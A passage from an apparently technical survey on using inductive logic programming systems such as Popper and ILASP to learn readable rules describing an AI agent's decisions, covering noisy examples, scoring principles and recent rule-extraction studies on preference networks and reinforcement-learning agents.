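These constraints save a great deal of work. With the 1,350 possible rule bodies counted earlier, each rule belongs to about 409 million of the 1.4 × 10¹¹ rule sets, and one request that the rule wrongly refuses is enough to exclude all of them.

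*Efficient Rule Induction by Ignoring Pointless Rules* (Cropper and Cerna, 2025) adds a further test to Popper. The resulting system, Reducer, also discards rules with a literal that excludes none of the recorded approvals, along with most longer versions of those rules. Together with a check for redundant literals, this test cuts learning times by up to 99%. But it can give an auditor a rule that is too broad. If the agent ignores a flagged flatmate when the order is worth less than £20, but the log contains no such order, Reducer will drop the condition on price.

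### Pruning with unreliable examples

Suppose the agent nearly always refuses late requests from standard customers but approves one. Rule A entails a refusal for that request, so Popper excludes all 409 million rule sets that contain rule A, including the right one. The 2020 version had no protection against this. Depending on the declarations, it would either find no rule set or replace rule A with several longer rules that avoid the exception.

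*Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (Wahlig, 2021) relaxed Popper's constraints. Noisy Popper keeps the best rule set it has found so far and excludes only rule sets that cannot beat it. For example, if a rule set misses 30 refusals, all of its specializations miss at least 30. Noisy Popper can discard them only after it has found a rule set whose errors and literals add up to less than 30. In experiments with trains, lists and games, it generally handled wrong labels better than the original Popper, but it took longer because it excluded fewer rule sets.

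A later system, MaxSynth, made this kind of search much more efficient. *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the state of the art for learning logic programs from noisy examples. MaxSynth tests individual rules and records which examples each one covers. A constraint solver, a program that searches large numbers of combinations, then picks the rules that work best together.

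### What ILASP adds

ILASP, which researchers have also applied to trained models, learns answer set programs. An answer set is, roughly, a set of facts that satisfies every rule in a program and contains nothing the rules don't support. One program can have several answer sets, so it can describe an agent that either refuses a request or asks for a photo, but never both.

Answer set programs also handle defaults and preferences. The rule `refuse(R) :- late(R), not excused(R)` refuses late requests by default, and other rules can define the excuses. Weak constraints express preferences by ranking the answer sets without ruling any out. Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, learned such a ranking from one person's choices between cars. The learned preferences, in order of priority, were for hybrids, automatic sedans, smaller engines,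 and sedans over SUVs. A similar ranking could describe how an agent chooses between a refund, a repair and a voucher.

The 2018 version, ILASP3, turns examples into conditions on the rule set. A rule set fits Cara's refusal only if at least one of its rules covers her request, and it fits Ben's approval only if none covers his. A solver finds the best rule set for the conditions collected so far. If that rule set gets an example wrong that ILASP3 hasn't yet translated, ILASP3 translates it and tries again. The final rule set has the best score of all those allowed, but ILASP3 has to list every possible rule before it starts. The auditor's 1,350 bodies would probably be manageable, since Law and colleagues handled 3,370 rules in one task. According to Cropper and Morel, ILASP3 struggles when rules can have many literals, because the list becomes too long.

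Each example has its own penalty, and the score of a rule set is its length plus the penalties of the examples it gets wrong. The search selects the rule set with the lowest score. A rule set must fit any example whose penalty is infinite.

Law and colleagues tested how well ILASP3 learns with this score when some examples are wrong. In one experiment, it learned what makes a network of points Hamiltonian, meaning that a round trip can visit every point exactly once. With up to 200 training networks and 20% of the labels wrong, the learned rules classified well over 90% of 1,000 new networks correctly. In another experiment, ILASP3 learned travelers' preferences from pairs of journeys. Accuracy was again above 90% with 20% of the pairs in the wrong order, and just under 80% with 40%. In a further set of tasks, when more than half of the labels were wrong, ILASP3 often learned the opposite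 relation, such as "greater than or equal to" instead of "less than", which is reasonable given such data.

In these experiments, the researchers flipped labels at random and the correct rules were available to the learner, but an auditor can't count on errors being random or on the correct rules being available.

### Why a decision may not fit

When the examples are a model's own outputs, they show what the model did, such as refusing a request. If one doesn't fit a rule, the cause must be something other than a careless annotator's mistake.

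One possible reason an example doesn't fit is sampling. A language model normally picks each word at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so an agent built on one may refuse a request today and approve the same request tomorrow. This resembles the noise in textbook theory, where every label has the same independent chance of flipping, except that an agent's answers are more likely to vary on borderline requests than on clear ones. The auditor can average out this variation by repeating a request.

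The facts about the request may also be wrong. A program that computes `same_address` by comparing text will treat "Flat 2, 10 High Street" and "10 High St, Flat 2" as different homes. If Cara and Eli write their address differently, even an auditor who has rule B will see no reason for her refusal. Repeating the request doesn't help, because the program makes the same mistake every time.

Finally, the agent may do something that the rule language cannot express. It might add up points for the value of the order, the age of the account and the tone of the message, and refuse when the total is too high. Rules with three yes-or-no conditions can only approximate this. A missing predicate has the same effect. The resulting errors are systematic and fall on particular groups of customers.

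In two surveys that Law and colleagues used, examples could fail to fit for different reasons. Some people who compared cars contradicted themselves, for example by preferring one car to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, so no ranking could fit their answers. In a survey about sushi, everyone gave a consistent order, but a ranking based on the seven recorded attributes may still not have fit, because a person may care about something those attributes leave out. ILASP3 treated both kinds of misfit as noise. It predicted 88% of the held-out choices between cars and 84% of those between types of sushi. We can't tell from these figures how many of the remaining errors came from inconsistent answers and how many from missing attributes.

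The auditor can investigate why some examples do not fit by examining them. If the agent gives a different decision when the auditor resubmits a request, sampling is the likely cause. If the decision stays the same, the auditor can check the facts against the raw records. If the facts are correct, the vocabulary or the form of the rules is too limited. A learner that treats all misfits as noise skips these checks, and its score determines how many misfits it can ignore.

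### The score that drops rule B

The usual score comes from the principle of minimum description length. It treats learning as a problem of describing the data briefly, by stating some rules and then listing the exceptions. Liu and Cropper (2025), in *Symbolic Snapshot Ensembles*, give the version that Popper can use:

score = number of literals + false positives + false negatives.

For the refund agent, a false positive is a request that the agent approved but the rules predict it would refuse, and a false negative is a refusal that the rules fail to predict. The learner searches for the rules with the lowest score.

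Rules A and B each have four literals, including the head. Suppose the auditor collects 573 decisions, the number the PAC formula gave for ε = δ = 0.05. On average, about three of those decisions are refusals that only rule B explains.

| Decisions | Penalty per missed refusal | Score of rule A alone | Score of rules A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 573 | 1 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 8 + 0 = 8 | rule B left out |
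| 2,000 | 1 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 8 + 0 = 8 | rule B kept |
| 573 | 10 | 4 + 30 = 34 | 8 + 0 = 8 | rule B kept |

At the standard setting, rule B has to explain at least five refusals to outweigh the penalty for its four literals. The chance of that is 16% with 573 decisions, 95% with about 1,830 and 97% with 2,000.

The agent in this example is perfectly consistent. All three missed refusals follow from a definite rule, but the score would be the same if they were random. Any score that lets a learner ignore noise also lets it ignore rare behavior.

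Law and colleagues used real data to learn rules for when two people in a surveillance video start or stop meeting. The data contained 24,530 pairs of consecutive moments, but the group of people meeting changed in only 22 of them. With a penalty of 1 for every example, they expected ILASP3 to learn no rules, because it could treat the 22 changes as noise, so they gave each change a penalty of 100. The resulting rules had an F1 score of 0.842, compared with 0.792 for OLED, a system designed for this kind of task. But OLED had higher recall (0.953 against 0.853), so an auditor who mainly wants to avoid missing anything might prefer its rules.

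The score behaves differently when the misfit is systematic. Suppose again that the auditor forgot to load `same_address`, so the learner can use only payment cards, phone numbers and devices. The earlier figures for 10,000 requests give the following scores.

| Rules | Literals | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 4 | 50 | 54 |
| plus payment cards | 8 | 33 | 41 |
| plus phone numbers | 12 | 27 | 39 |
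| plus devices | 16 | 25 | 41 |
| Rules A and B, if `same_address` were available | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The learner stops after the rule about phone numbers and counts the remaining 27 errors as noise. If the auditor collects 50,000 requests, the rule about devices corrects ten errors instead of two, so the learner adds it. The description gets longer and is still wrong about 125 requests. If the errors were random noise, the description wouldn't get longer, because a rule that happens to match some errors in one batch is unlikely to match those in the next. Collecting more decisions can therefore help the auditor tell a missing predicate from noise.

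### Ways to keep rare rules

The simplest remedy is to collect more decisions, but rarer behavior requires more of them. If rule B alone explained 0.05% of requests instead of 0.5%, the auditor would need about 18,300 decisions for the same 95% chance of keeping the rule.

A higher penalty needs no extra data, but it also makes random refusals more influential. At a penalty of 10, one missed refusal outweighs a rule with four literals. If the agent also refused 1% of requests at random, 573 decisions would include about six such refusals, and the learner would add a false rule for each one it could single out with three conditions. A penalty of 2 would be safer because three refusals would still justify rule B, while one random refusal would not justify any rule. But to choose that number, the auditor must know roughly how often the rare behavior occurs, and an auditor looking for unknown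 rules doesn't.

Penalties work best when it is clear in advance which examples are important. Law and colleagues knew which 22 moments in the video involved a change. In other tasks, they weighted positive examples in proportion to the share of negative ones, and vice versa, so that the rarer class counted for more. The refund auditor could likewise weight refusals more heavily than approvals. This helps if refusals are rare overall, but it helps less if rule A produces so many that refusals are common and only one of the reasons for them is rare.

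Another option is to put accuracy strictly ahead of length. Cropper and Cerna minimize the number of errors first and use length only to break ties, which keeps rule B with 573 decisions. Liu and Cropper also tested a score that minimizes false negatives first, then false positives, then length. This score is fragile, even though it seems ideal for an audit that must not miss a refusal. Suppose the agent, by chance, refuses one punctual request from a premium customer who lives alone, as Gus does. If the records contain nothing else about that customer, the only rule that covers the request is `refuse(R) :- customer(R,C)`. The learner would then return a description in which the agent refuses everybody, because any description without that rule would miss this one refusal.

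The auditor can also look at rule sets that scored slightly worse than the best. At 573 decisions, rules A and B score 8 and rule A alone scores 7, so a list of every rule set within two points of the best would include the correct pair, probably among many wrong rule sets. Liu and Cropper have Popper save rule sets during the search, but only those that equal or beat the best score so far. Popper would find rule A first, so it would never save the pair. Their method then combines the saved rule sets by a weighted vote, which significantly improved accuracy in 45 of 111 tests and reduced it in three. But a weighted vote is harder to read than a single rule set, which makes it a worse specification.

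If the auditor can query the agent, investigating the misfits directly takes less effort. Resubmitting the three requests behind the missed refusals 17 times each takes 51 queries. If the agent refuses nearly every time, the refusals aren't random, and the auditor can set an infinite penalty for leaving them unexplained and run the learner again. The learner must then explain them, using rule B if it has the right predicates or some substitute if it doesn't. The auditor can also go back to the coin-toss requests. About 215 of 573 such requests depend on rule B alone, so the learner would keep the rule under any reasonable score. This works only if the auditor already suspects that flatmates might matter.

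### Counting in bits

The description-length score gives one literal and one error the same weight, which is convenient but arbitrary. Minimum message length, a related principle, derives their relative weights from probabilities.

Imagine sending the agent's decisions to someone who already has the shop's records. The first part of the message states the rules and the second part states the decisions, using the rules to save space. In the best possible code, something with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send. The total length for a hypothesis h and examples E is therefore

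−log₂ P(h) − log₂ P(E | h).

Here P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing any examples, and P(E | h) is the probability of the examples if the hypothesis is true. In the version by Sharma and colleagues, the first part also includes the estimated reliability of the rules' predictions. Predicates that hold for many objects take fewer bits, so the learner prefers general rules. In their worked example, the rule "f(X) holds if X is prime" classifies two of three numbers correctly. The hypothesis takes 12.1 bits and the examples take 5.4.

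A simplified version of this calculation shows the effect on rule B. At 4.3 bits per literal, as before, the rule's body takes 13 bits. Without the rule, the sender has to list the three missed refusals as exceptions. There are about 31 million ways to choose three requests out of 573, so the list takes 25 bits. Rule B saves 12 bits, and the learner keeps it. Listing two missed refusals would take 17 bits, which is still more than the rule takes, but listing one would take only nine. Rule B therefore needs to explain two refusals instead of five, and the chance of finding enough of them among 573 decisions rises from 16% to 78%.

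The exchange rate also depends on the amount of noise. If the rules already get 10% of the decisions wrong for other reasons, the message has to describe many exceptions anyway, and each further one adds only about 3.2 bits. Rule B then has to explain five refusals to justify its length, as it does under the description-length score. The search can therefore still miss a rule that rarely applies if the agent behaves inconsistently.

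Sharma and colleagues compared the two principles on 30 tasks, including drug design, visual puzzles and games. For each task they generated 10,000 random rule sets and used each score to pick the best one. They found no significant difference on the standard tasks, or after adding noise by giving between 10% and 50% of the examples a random label. At the 50% level, roughly a quarter of the labels would actually have changed. The researchers suspect that their method assumed too little noise and would do better with a more carefully chosen prior.

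Message length did better when examples were few or one-sided. It was significantly more accurate at all eight sample sizes, from one example to 500, and the largest gain, 6.8 percentage points, came with a single example. It also did better in 11 of 12 tests that varied the balance of positive and negative examples. In a separate experiment with an approximate score and a proper search, the gain was 9.2 points with only positive examples and 25.9 with only negative ones.

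The results for one-sided data matter to an auditor who has only a file of complaints from refused customers. Under the description-length score, the best explanation is that the agent refuses everybody, since that rule is short and makes no errors. Message length penalizes this rule because, if the agent refused every request, the file would be unlikely to contain only late requests and requests from people with flagged flatmates.

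However, the message-length score is harder to optimize. Unlike MaxSynth, which guarantees the best rule set by description length, Sharma and colleagues' search doesn't guarantee the best one by message length. The user also has to state in advance how reliable the rules are likely to be.

### Rules for sequences of events

Some behavior depends on what happened earlier. For example, an agent might approve a refund only after asking for a receipt and then a photo. A reward machine can represent this dependence. It is a finite automaton that tracks progress through a task and determines when the agent earns a reward. In one standard test, an agent moves around a grid that represents an office and has to fetch coffee and take it to a particular room without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in one state, moves to a second when the agent reaches the coffee, and accepts when the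 agent then reaches the room. Stepping on a decoration leads to a rejecting state.

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) used ILASP to learn reward machines while the agent was learning the task. It assumed that the agent knows for certain whether it has succeeded or failed, but that its sensors sometimes misreport events. In the refund auditor example, this would mean that the labels are correct but some of the predicates are wrong.

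Such errors do more damage when an event is rare. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, both when coffee is present and when it isn't. Only two of the grid's 108 cells have coffee, so most of the agent's steps could produce a false alarm. When the sensor reports coffee, it is right only 65% of the time. A language model that flags legal threats in customers' messages would have the same problem if few customers made them.

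The Prob-IRM method handles uncertain sensor readings by turning each recorded run into ten possible versions, drawing every event at random according to its probability. Each distinct version becomes an ILASP example, and the penalty for ignoring it grows with the number of times it was drawn. ILASP can therefore ignore unlikely versions at a low penalty.

Rare but genuine runs have low penalties too, and Parac and colleagues warn that this risks "the loss of valid but rare behaviours". The risk increases as the agent improves, because it settles on one good route and the others disappear from the record. Prob-IRM compensates by generating extra examples from the machine it has already learned and giving them a quarter of the normal weight. An auditor could likewise add examples from an earlier description of a model, so that the learner doesn't drop a rule just because nobody has triggered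 it recently. These examples can't reveal new rules, and they could preserve a rule that the model no longer follows.

The 2024 experiments began with noise only in the sensors for the first events in each task, whose reports were correct 90%, 80% or 50% of the time. Agents with learned machines usually did about as well as those with hand-written ones. The exceptions were the noisiest version of a task with both coffee and mail, and the two noisiest versions of a task that involved visiting four places in order. When all the relevant sensors were noisy, learning became unreliable once fewer than about 75% of reports were correct, and at 50% it didn't finish within 24 hours.

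The 2026 version uses neural networks to control the agent and also works in a continuous environment with moving balls. It solved nearly all the tasks when reports were correct 80% or 90% of the time. An older method that treats its sensor readings as correct did well on most tasks without noise, but much worse when there was noise. Longer tasks remained difficult. When reports were 80% accurate, agents did well if they had to visit up to three places in order, began to fail at four and mostly failed at five. If each of five necessary events has an 80% chance of being reported correctly, all five reports are correct in only about a third of runs, even before counting false alarms elsewhere.

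In one test, all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, and agents with learned machines did better than agents with the correct, handwritten one. With the correct machine, small probabilities of a false reading accumulated until the agent wrongly concluded that it had finished. The learned machines were less sensitive to false readings. That helped agents complete the task, but it would be a defect in a specification, because the learned machines reflected the sensors' errors as well as the task.

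## Rules extracted from a preference model and from reinforcement-learning agents

In 2026, two groups used ILASP to describe trained neural networks. One group extracted rules from networks that predict which recipe a person prefers, and the other from agents that had learned by trial and error to drive, move shelves and play a game. The rules are short enough to read, but they leave much of each model's behavior unexplained.

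### Networks that compare recipes

In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) started with 100 popular recipes from an Italian cooking website. They asked 54 people to rank 21 recipes each, in three overlapping lists of ten. For each of a person's 210 possible pairs, they used the lists to identify which recipe the person preferred, and labeled the pair uncertain if the lists didn't determine the order. About 17% of pairs were uncertain.

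They then trained a separate network for each person. Each network takes 17 numbers for each of two recipes, passes them through two hidden layers of 64 units, and returns one of the three answers. It has at most about 11,000 weights, the numbers that training adjusts. On pairs held back from training, the networks' answers were correct 82.7% of the time on average. They extracted rules for the ten people whose networks were most accurate.

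To describe a network, the researchers drew random pairs of recipes, recorded the network's answers, and gave the pairs and answers to ILASP as examples. This step doesn't use the person's own answers. But each network had trained on only 21 of the 100 recipes, so about 96% of random pairs contain at least one recipe outside its training set.

ILASP also had to describe ingredients using only 12 broad groups, such as meat, because more would have made it too slow. The networks' inputs came from 36 narrower classes, such as chicken and pork. A network can therefore learn that somebody likes chicken and hates pork, which no rule about `meat` can express. ILASP's other predicates covered the type of course, cost, difficulty, preparation time and cooking methods.

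### One theory in English

The learned theories consist of weak constraints, which ILASP had also used for people's choices between cars. Each constraint adds a penalty to a recipe, and the recipe with the lower penalty is preferred. For example, `:~ value(stewing,V). [V@4]` adds a penalty of V at priority level 4, where V is the importance of stewing in the recipe. A minus sign turns the penalty into a reward. The highest level is compared first, and a lower level counts only if the two recipes tie at every level above it.

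The table shows a typical theory from the study, in slightly simplified notation and with the highest priority first.

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `:~ value(dairies,V), category(3). [V@5]` | In a first course, dairy counts against the recipe |
| `:~ value(stewing,V). [V@4]` | Stewing counts against it |
| `:~ value(difficulty,V). [-V@3]` | Difficulty counts in its favor |
| `:~ value(meat,V). [-V@2]` | Meat counts in its favor |
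| `:~ value(vegetables,V). [-V@1]` | Vegetables count in its favor |

Suppose the network compares a lasagne, which is a first course with a dairy value of 4, and a beef stew, which is a second course. The lasagne gets a penalty of 4 at level 5 and the stew gets none, so the theory predicts that the network chooses the stew. This difference at level 5 decides the comparison, so the penalty for stewing has no effect. Vegetables matter only if the two recipes tie on everything else, and the theory predicts "uncertain" only if they tie on vegetables too.

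Fossemò and colleagues' summary of the theory correctly lists which features raise or lower a recipe's ranking, but it omits their order of priority. Someone who read only the summary couldn't tell that a little cheese in a pasta dish outweighs any amount of meat.

### Fidelity and running time

A global approximation is one theory for all pairs of recipes. The researchers limited each theory to five constraints and tested it on 105 further pairs. Because the search was slow, they also tried two ways of simplifying the features with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the combinations of features, called components, that account for the most variation between recipes.

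The indirect method uses PCA only to select features. The researchers kept a feature if its weight in one of the leading components was more than two standard deviations above the average weight, ignoring signs. With eight components, this kept 15 of the 48 features. The direct method uses the components themselves as predicates in place of the features. The table gives averages over the ten networks, with eight components for the indirect method and ten for the direct one.

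| Training pairs | Features | Fidelity | Time | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | all | 66.6% | 72 seconds | 3.5 |
| 45 | indirect PCA | 68.2% | 64 seconds | 3.8 |
| 45 | direct PCA | 70.2% | 5 seconds | 1.6 |
| 105 | all | 71.6% | 1 hour 42 minutes | 5.0 |
| 105 | indirect PCA | 73.7% | 16 minutes | 4.9 |
| 105 | direct PCA | 72.4% | 13 seconds | 1.6 |
| 190 | all | 65.0% | 6 hours 10 minutes | 5.0 |
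| 190 | indirect PCA | 65.8% | 1 hour 53 minutes | 5.0 |
| 190 | direct PCA | 69.3% | 25 seconds | 1.8 |

The best theories therefore differed from the network on about one pair in four. With 105 test pairs for each of ten networks, the sampling error of each average is about 1.4 points or more. The gains of one or two points from indirect PCA could therefore be due to chance, but the savings in time are far too large for chance to explain.

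Direct PCA is the fastest method, but each component mixes all the features, so a reader can't interpret a constraint on "component 3". The researchers therefore translate each component back into the few features with the largest weights. The table gives the fidelity of the theory before this translation. The readable version drops the other features, so it may match the network less well.

Fidelity fell when the number of example pairs rose from 105 to 190. Fossemò and colleagues found that the larger set happened to resemble the networks' training data less, and they suspect that the networks make more errors on unfamiliar pairs. Their answers on such pairs may be too erratic for five constraints to capture.

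The form of the rules is only one obstacle. When ILASP learned from the people's own answers, using indirect PCA, it predicted 77.5% of the held-out answers correctly, though the search took 43 hours. The comparison is rough because each person's answers covered only 21 recipes.

### Explaining one answer at a time

A local approximation describes the network only near one pair of recipes. The researchers added random noise to the features of the two recipes, ran the network on the altered pairs, and had ILASP learn a theory from the outputs. They then checked whether the theory matched the network's output for the original pair. The table shows results for indirect PCA with 105 altered pairs per theory.

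| Standard deviation of the noise | Fidelity | Time per theory | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8% | 16 minutes | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 86.1% | 3 minutes | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 96.8% | 4 seconds | 1.1 |
| 0.001 | 98.1% | 4 seconds | 1.0 |

The 98.1% is less impressive than it looks because a theory can pass the test by repeating a single answer. When the noise is small, the network gives nearly all the altered pairs the same answer as the original. Fossemò and colleagues themselves prefer a standard deviation of 0.1, where the theories still have some content.

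For 5–10% of the original pairs, ILASP returned no constraints, mostly because the network was uncertain about nearly all the altered pairs. The researchers excluded these cases from the results, reasoning that an empty theory can't be tested. But an empty theory gives every recipe a cost of zero, so it predicts a tie, which was probably the right answer in most of these cases.

Local theories are also slow to produce in bulk. Theories for 105 pairs of recipes, each using 190 altered pairs, would take nearly 12 hours, compared with less than two for a global theory. And the auditor couldn't use a local theory about Cara's refund request to predict which other customers the agent would refuse, which is what a specification is for.

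### From a state and an action to an example

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) studies models that act in a sequence of steps. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives rewards for good outcomes. Training produces a policy, which determines the agent's action in each state of the environment.

The researchers used three environments. In the first, a car crosses an intersection with up to 14 other vehicles, and at each step it can slow down, speed up or keep its speed ("idle"). In the second, two robots in a warehouse bring requested shelves to a delivery point. In the third, two agents try to stay close to a target and keep an adversary away from it. The adversary doesn't know which of two landmarks is the target.

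A hand-written feature map turns each state into facts. At the intersection, `same_lane(3)` means that vehicle 3 is in the car's lane, and `obs_is_far(7,40)` means that vehicle 7 is more than 40 units away. Other predicates describe which vehicles are close, directly ahead or crossing. Suppose these two facts hold and the car slows down. The ILASP example then has three parts:

- the context, `same_lane(3)` and `obs_is_far(7,40)`
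- the action that the rules must entail, `slower`
- the actions that they must not entail, `faster` and `idle`.

In the rules learned for the trained car, speed depends mainly on the distance to vehicles crossing the intersection, and the car accelerates only if nothing is in its way.

The network receives every vehicle's speed and heading, but the feature map uses only positions. The rules therefore can't distinguish a nearby vehicle that is approaching from one that is leaving, and they can't include the car's own speed. This is probably why the rules captured `idle` less well than the other two actions. Veronese and colleagues explain that holding a low speed is quite different from holding a high one. Since the network's input includes speed, an auditor could add a predicate for the car's speed and test whether the rules then capture `idle` as well as the other actions.

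### Driving rules, taken literally

A reader can find a lot by checking the rules from an earlier driving experiment word for word. In *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*, Veronese, Meli and colleagues (2023) trained a car to reach a goal on a small grid with two pedestrians, giving pedestrians' safety priority over both passengers' safety and reaching the goal. ILASP learned three rules in about five seconds. In these rules, D is a direction, G is the distance to the goal, and P is a distance to a pedestrian.

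`move_fast(D) :- goal_pos(D,G), G > 1, ped_pos(D,P), P > 2.`

The car moves fast toward the goal if the goal is more than one cell away and a pedestrian is more than two cells away in that direction.

`move_slow(D) :- goal_pos(D,G), G < 2, ped_pos(D,P), P > 0.`

The car moves slowly if the goal is less than two cells away and a pedestrian is in that direction but not in the car's cell.

`move_slow(D) :- goal_pos(D,G), G > 2, not ped_pos(D,P), distance(P).`

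The third rule applies when the goal is distant and there is some distance P at which no pedestrian stands, and it has the car move slowly toward the goal. The rule seems to mean that no pedestrian is in that direction, but its condition is weaker, and with only two pedestrians on the grid it is nearly always met. If the goal and a pedestrian are both three cells ahead, the car should move fast under the first rule and slowly under the third. The first rule doesn't apply on an empty road, so no rule has the car drive fast there.

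Veronese and colleagues interpret the rules as evidence that the agent learned to put pedestrians' safety ahead of speed. The rules do make the car slow in many situations, but they also describe a preference for driving fast only when a pedestrian is ahead, which a safety engineer would hardly expect. Either the agent behaves strangely or the rules describe it badly, and testing the agent on an empty road could show which.

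The rules fit about 70% of the examples. Each recorded step produced two examples, one requiring the action that the agent took and one forbidding the others. A rule set that recommends nothing would score 50%, because it satisfies every example of the second kind. The rules could therefore score 70% even if they recommended the agent's action in only 40% of the steps.

The researchers also let the rules drive the car in 1,000 random scenarios, with the car moving slowly by default when no rule applied. The car reached the goal in 4.2 steps on average, against 5.3 with the original agent, and hit pedestrians about equally often (0.07 and 0.08 collisions per run). But it hit obstacles 0.33 times per run, whereas with the original agent it never did. About four-fifths of those collisions apparently came from the default move. None of the three rules uses the available predicate for obstacles.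 This omission was not visible in the 70% figure but showed up when the rules drove the car.

### The activation rate

The 2026 study measures agreement differently. For each action a, the activation rate is

α(a) = (steps where the agent took a and the rules recommend a) / (steps where the agent took a).

Suppose ILASP had learned these two rules for the intersection:

`faster :- obs_is_far(X,40).`

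`slower :- obs_is_close(X,20).`

The table applies them to an invented trace of eight steps.

| Step | Some vehicle beyond 40 | Some vehicle within 20 | Agent's action | Rules recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | faster | faster |
| 2 | yes | no | faster | faster |
| 3 | yes | yes | slower | faster, slower |
| 4 | yes | yes | slower | faster, slower |
| 5 | yes | yes | faster | faster, slower |
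| 6 | no | yes | slower | slower |
| 7 | yes | no | idle | faster |
| 8 | no | no | idle | nothing |

The agent sped up three times, and the rules recommended `faster` each time, so α(faster) = 3/3 = 100%. The same calculation gives α(slower) = 3/3 = 100% and α(idle) = 0/2 = 0%. But the rules recommended the agent's action and no other in only three of the eight steps. They recommended `faster` in six steps, and the agent did something else in three of them.

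The activation rate measures recall. It covers only the steps where the agent took the action in question, so it doesn't count these extra recommendations. If the auditor added the rules `faster.`, `slower.` and `idle.`, which have no conditions, all three rates would rise to 100%, but the rules would recommend all three actions at every step and so wouldn't help predict which one the agent would take.

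ILASP's own examples are stricter, since each one excludes the actions the agent didn't take. This discourages rules that recommend every action, but ILASP may leave some examples unexplained, so the learned rules can still recommend several actions at once. An auditor should report both the activation rate and the share of steps in which the rules recommend only the action the agent took.

### Rates in the warehouse and the adversary game

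In the warehouse, the activation rate of the full rule set rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The paper defines this rate as a sum over the actions, so a perfect rule set for the four warehouse actions would score 400%. Even if the reported 30% is an average, it is low, because choosing one of the four actions at random would match the agent 25% of the time. The rules may still do better than chance in the states where they recommend an action.

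Separate rates for each action are more informative. The rate for `load`, which picks up or puts down a shelf, rose substantially during training, while the rates for movements hardly changed. Veronese and colleagues point out that a robot can replace one movement with others, such as a right turn with three left turns, but has no substitute for loading. The rate for `load` also fell the least when they applied the rules to larger warehouses.

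The printed rules for one warehouse robot similarly vary in quality. One makes an unloaded robot move forward if a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north, and another makes it load a requested shelf in its own cell. Both are sensible, but a third makes a robot carrying a requested shelf move forward if the other robot is at any visible distance to the east. This rule has no obvious purpose and may reflect only a coincidence in the recorded traces.

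In the adversary game, the rate at which the rules predicted the adversary's up and down moves fell to zero during training. The two landmarks were often nearly level with each other, so the adversary learned to move mainly sideways and rarely moved up or down. The drop was visible because each direction had its own rate.

### Features and distances between rule sets

Another metric, feature coverage, measures how often a predicate f appears in the rules:

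φ(f) = (body literals that use f) / (all body literals).

The warehouse robot's ten rules contain 24 such literals, not counting numeric comparisons. The predicate for what the robot is carrying accounts for ten (42%), requested shelves for eight (33%), and the delivery point and the other robot for three each (12.5%).

This metric counts mentions, so a literal in a rule that never applies counts as much as one in a rule that applies constantly. Veronese and colleagues therefore also scrambled the arguments of one predicate at a time and measured how far the activation rate fell. In the warehouse, scrambling the robot's load or the positions of requested shelves lowered the rate most, and scrambling the other robot's position lowered it least. This shows which predicates the rules depend on, but the network may also rely on information that the rules missed.

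The last two metrics compare two rule sets, H₁ and H₂. Syntactic distance compares the bodies of their rules for an action:

λ = 1 − (bodies in both) / (bodies in either).

If two rule sets each have three bodies for `forward` and share two of them, there are four different bodies, so λ = 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Two bodies that differ only in a limit, such as "at most 1" and "at most 2", count as entirely different, even if that difference rarely affects a decision.

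Semantic distance compares what the rule sets conclude from the same facts c:

δ(c) = 1 − (conclusions of both) / (conclusions of either).

If one rule set recommends only `faster` and the other recommends both `faster` and `slower`, then δ = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The researchers average δ over many states. An auditor could use δ to check whether an update has changed a model's behavior and in which states.

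During training, the two warehouse robots' rules became more alike in meaning for every action except turning right, but their syntactic distance hardly fell. In the adversary game, the two defenders' rules differed from each other almost as much as from the adversary's, probably because each defender covered a different landmark.

The distances also kept changing after the agents' rewards had leveled off, and Veronese and colleagues conclude that the policies were still developing. This is plausible, but rules that cover so few of an agent's actions could also change because ILASP found a different partial description of the same policy. Comparing two rule sets learned from separate recordings of one unchanged agent would show how much distance arises this way.

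### How far the results carry

In both studies, researchers chose the predicates by hand, and in the recipe study they also assigned each ingredient's importance in each recipe. These choices probably explain some of the misfit, since the rules couldn't mention pork or the car's speed. The auditor's check for a missing predicate, looking for inputs with the same description but different outputs, would have shown how much of the misfit they explain, but neither group reports such a check.

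Neither group trained a network to follow a known rule and then tested whether ILASP recovered it, which would be the most direct test of the method. Rare behavior would have been especially hard to find in the recipe study. If a rule affected 0.5% of inputs, as the refund agent's rule B does, a sample of 105 pairs would have only a 41% chance of containing at least one case.

The studies also didn't test whether people understand the rules. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) criticize research on explaining reinforcement-learning agents for routinely leaving people out of evaluations or asking them only how confident they feel. They call for objective measurements of how well people perform with an explanation. Veronese and colleagues also object to relying on opinions, but their metrics involve no people,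 so they can't show whether a reader would notice that a driving rule requires a pedestrian.

These models are tiny by current standards. A language model with a trillion weights is about 90 million times the size of a recipe network. The reinforcement-learning agents also have simple inputs (six numbers per vehicle at the intersection), and networks for such tasks usually have well under a million weights.

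ILASP uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so the number of weights doesn't directly slow it down. But the search already took six hours with 48 features and 190 pairs. The recipe networks and the agents choose between three or four outputs, whereas a language model reads and writes open-ended text. Fossemò and colleagues note that another system would first have to extract concepts from raw text. The refund agent's decisions are much closer in scale to these experiments if the auditor describes only refusals and approvals.

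## Checking that the rules match the model

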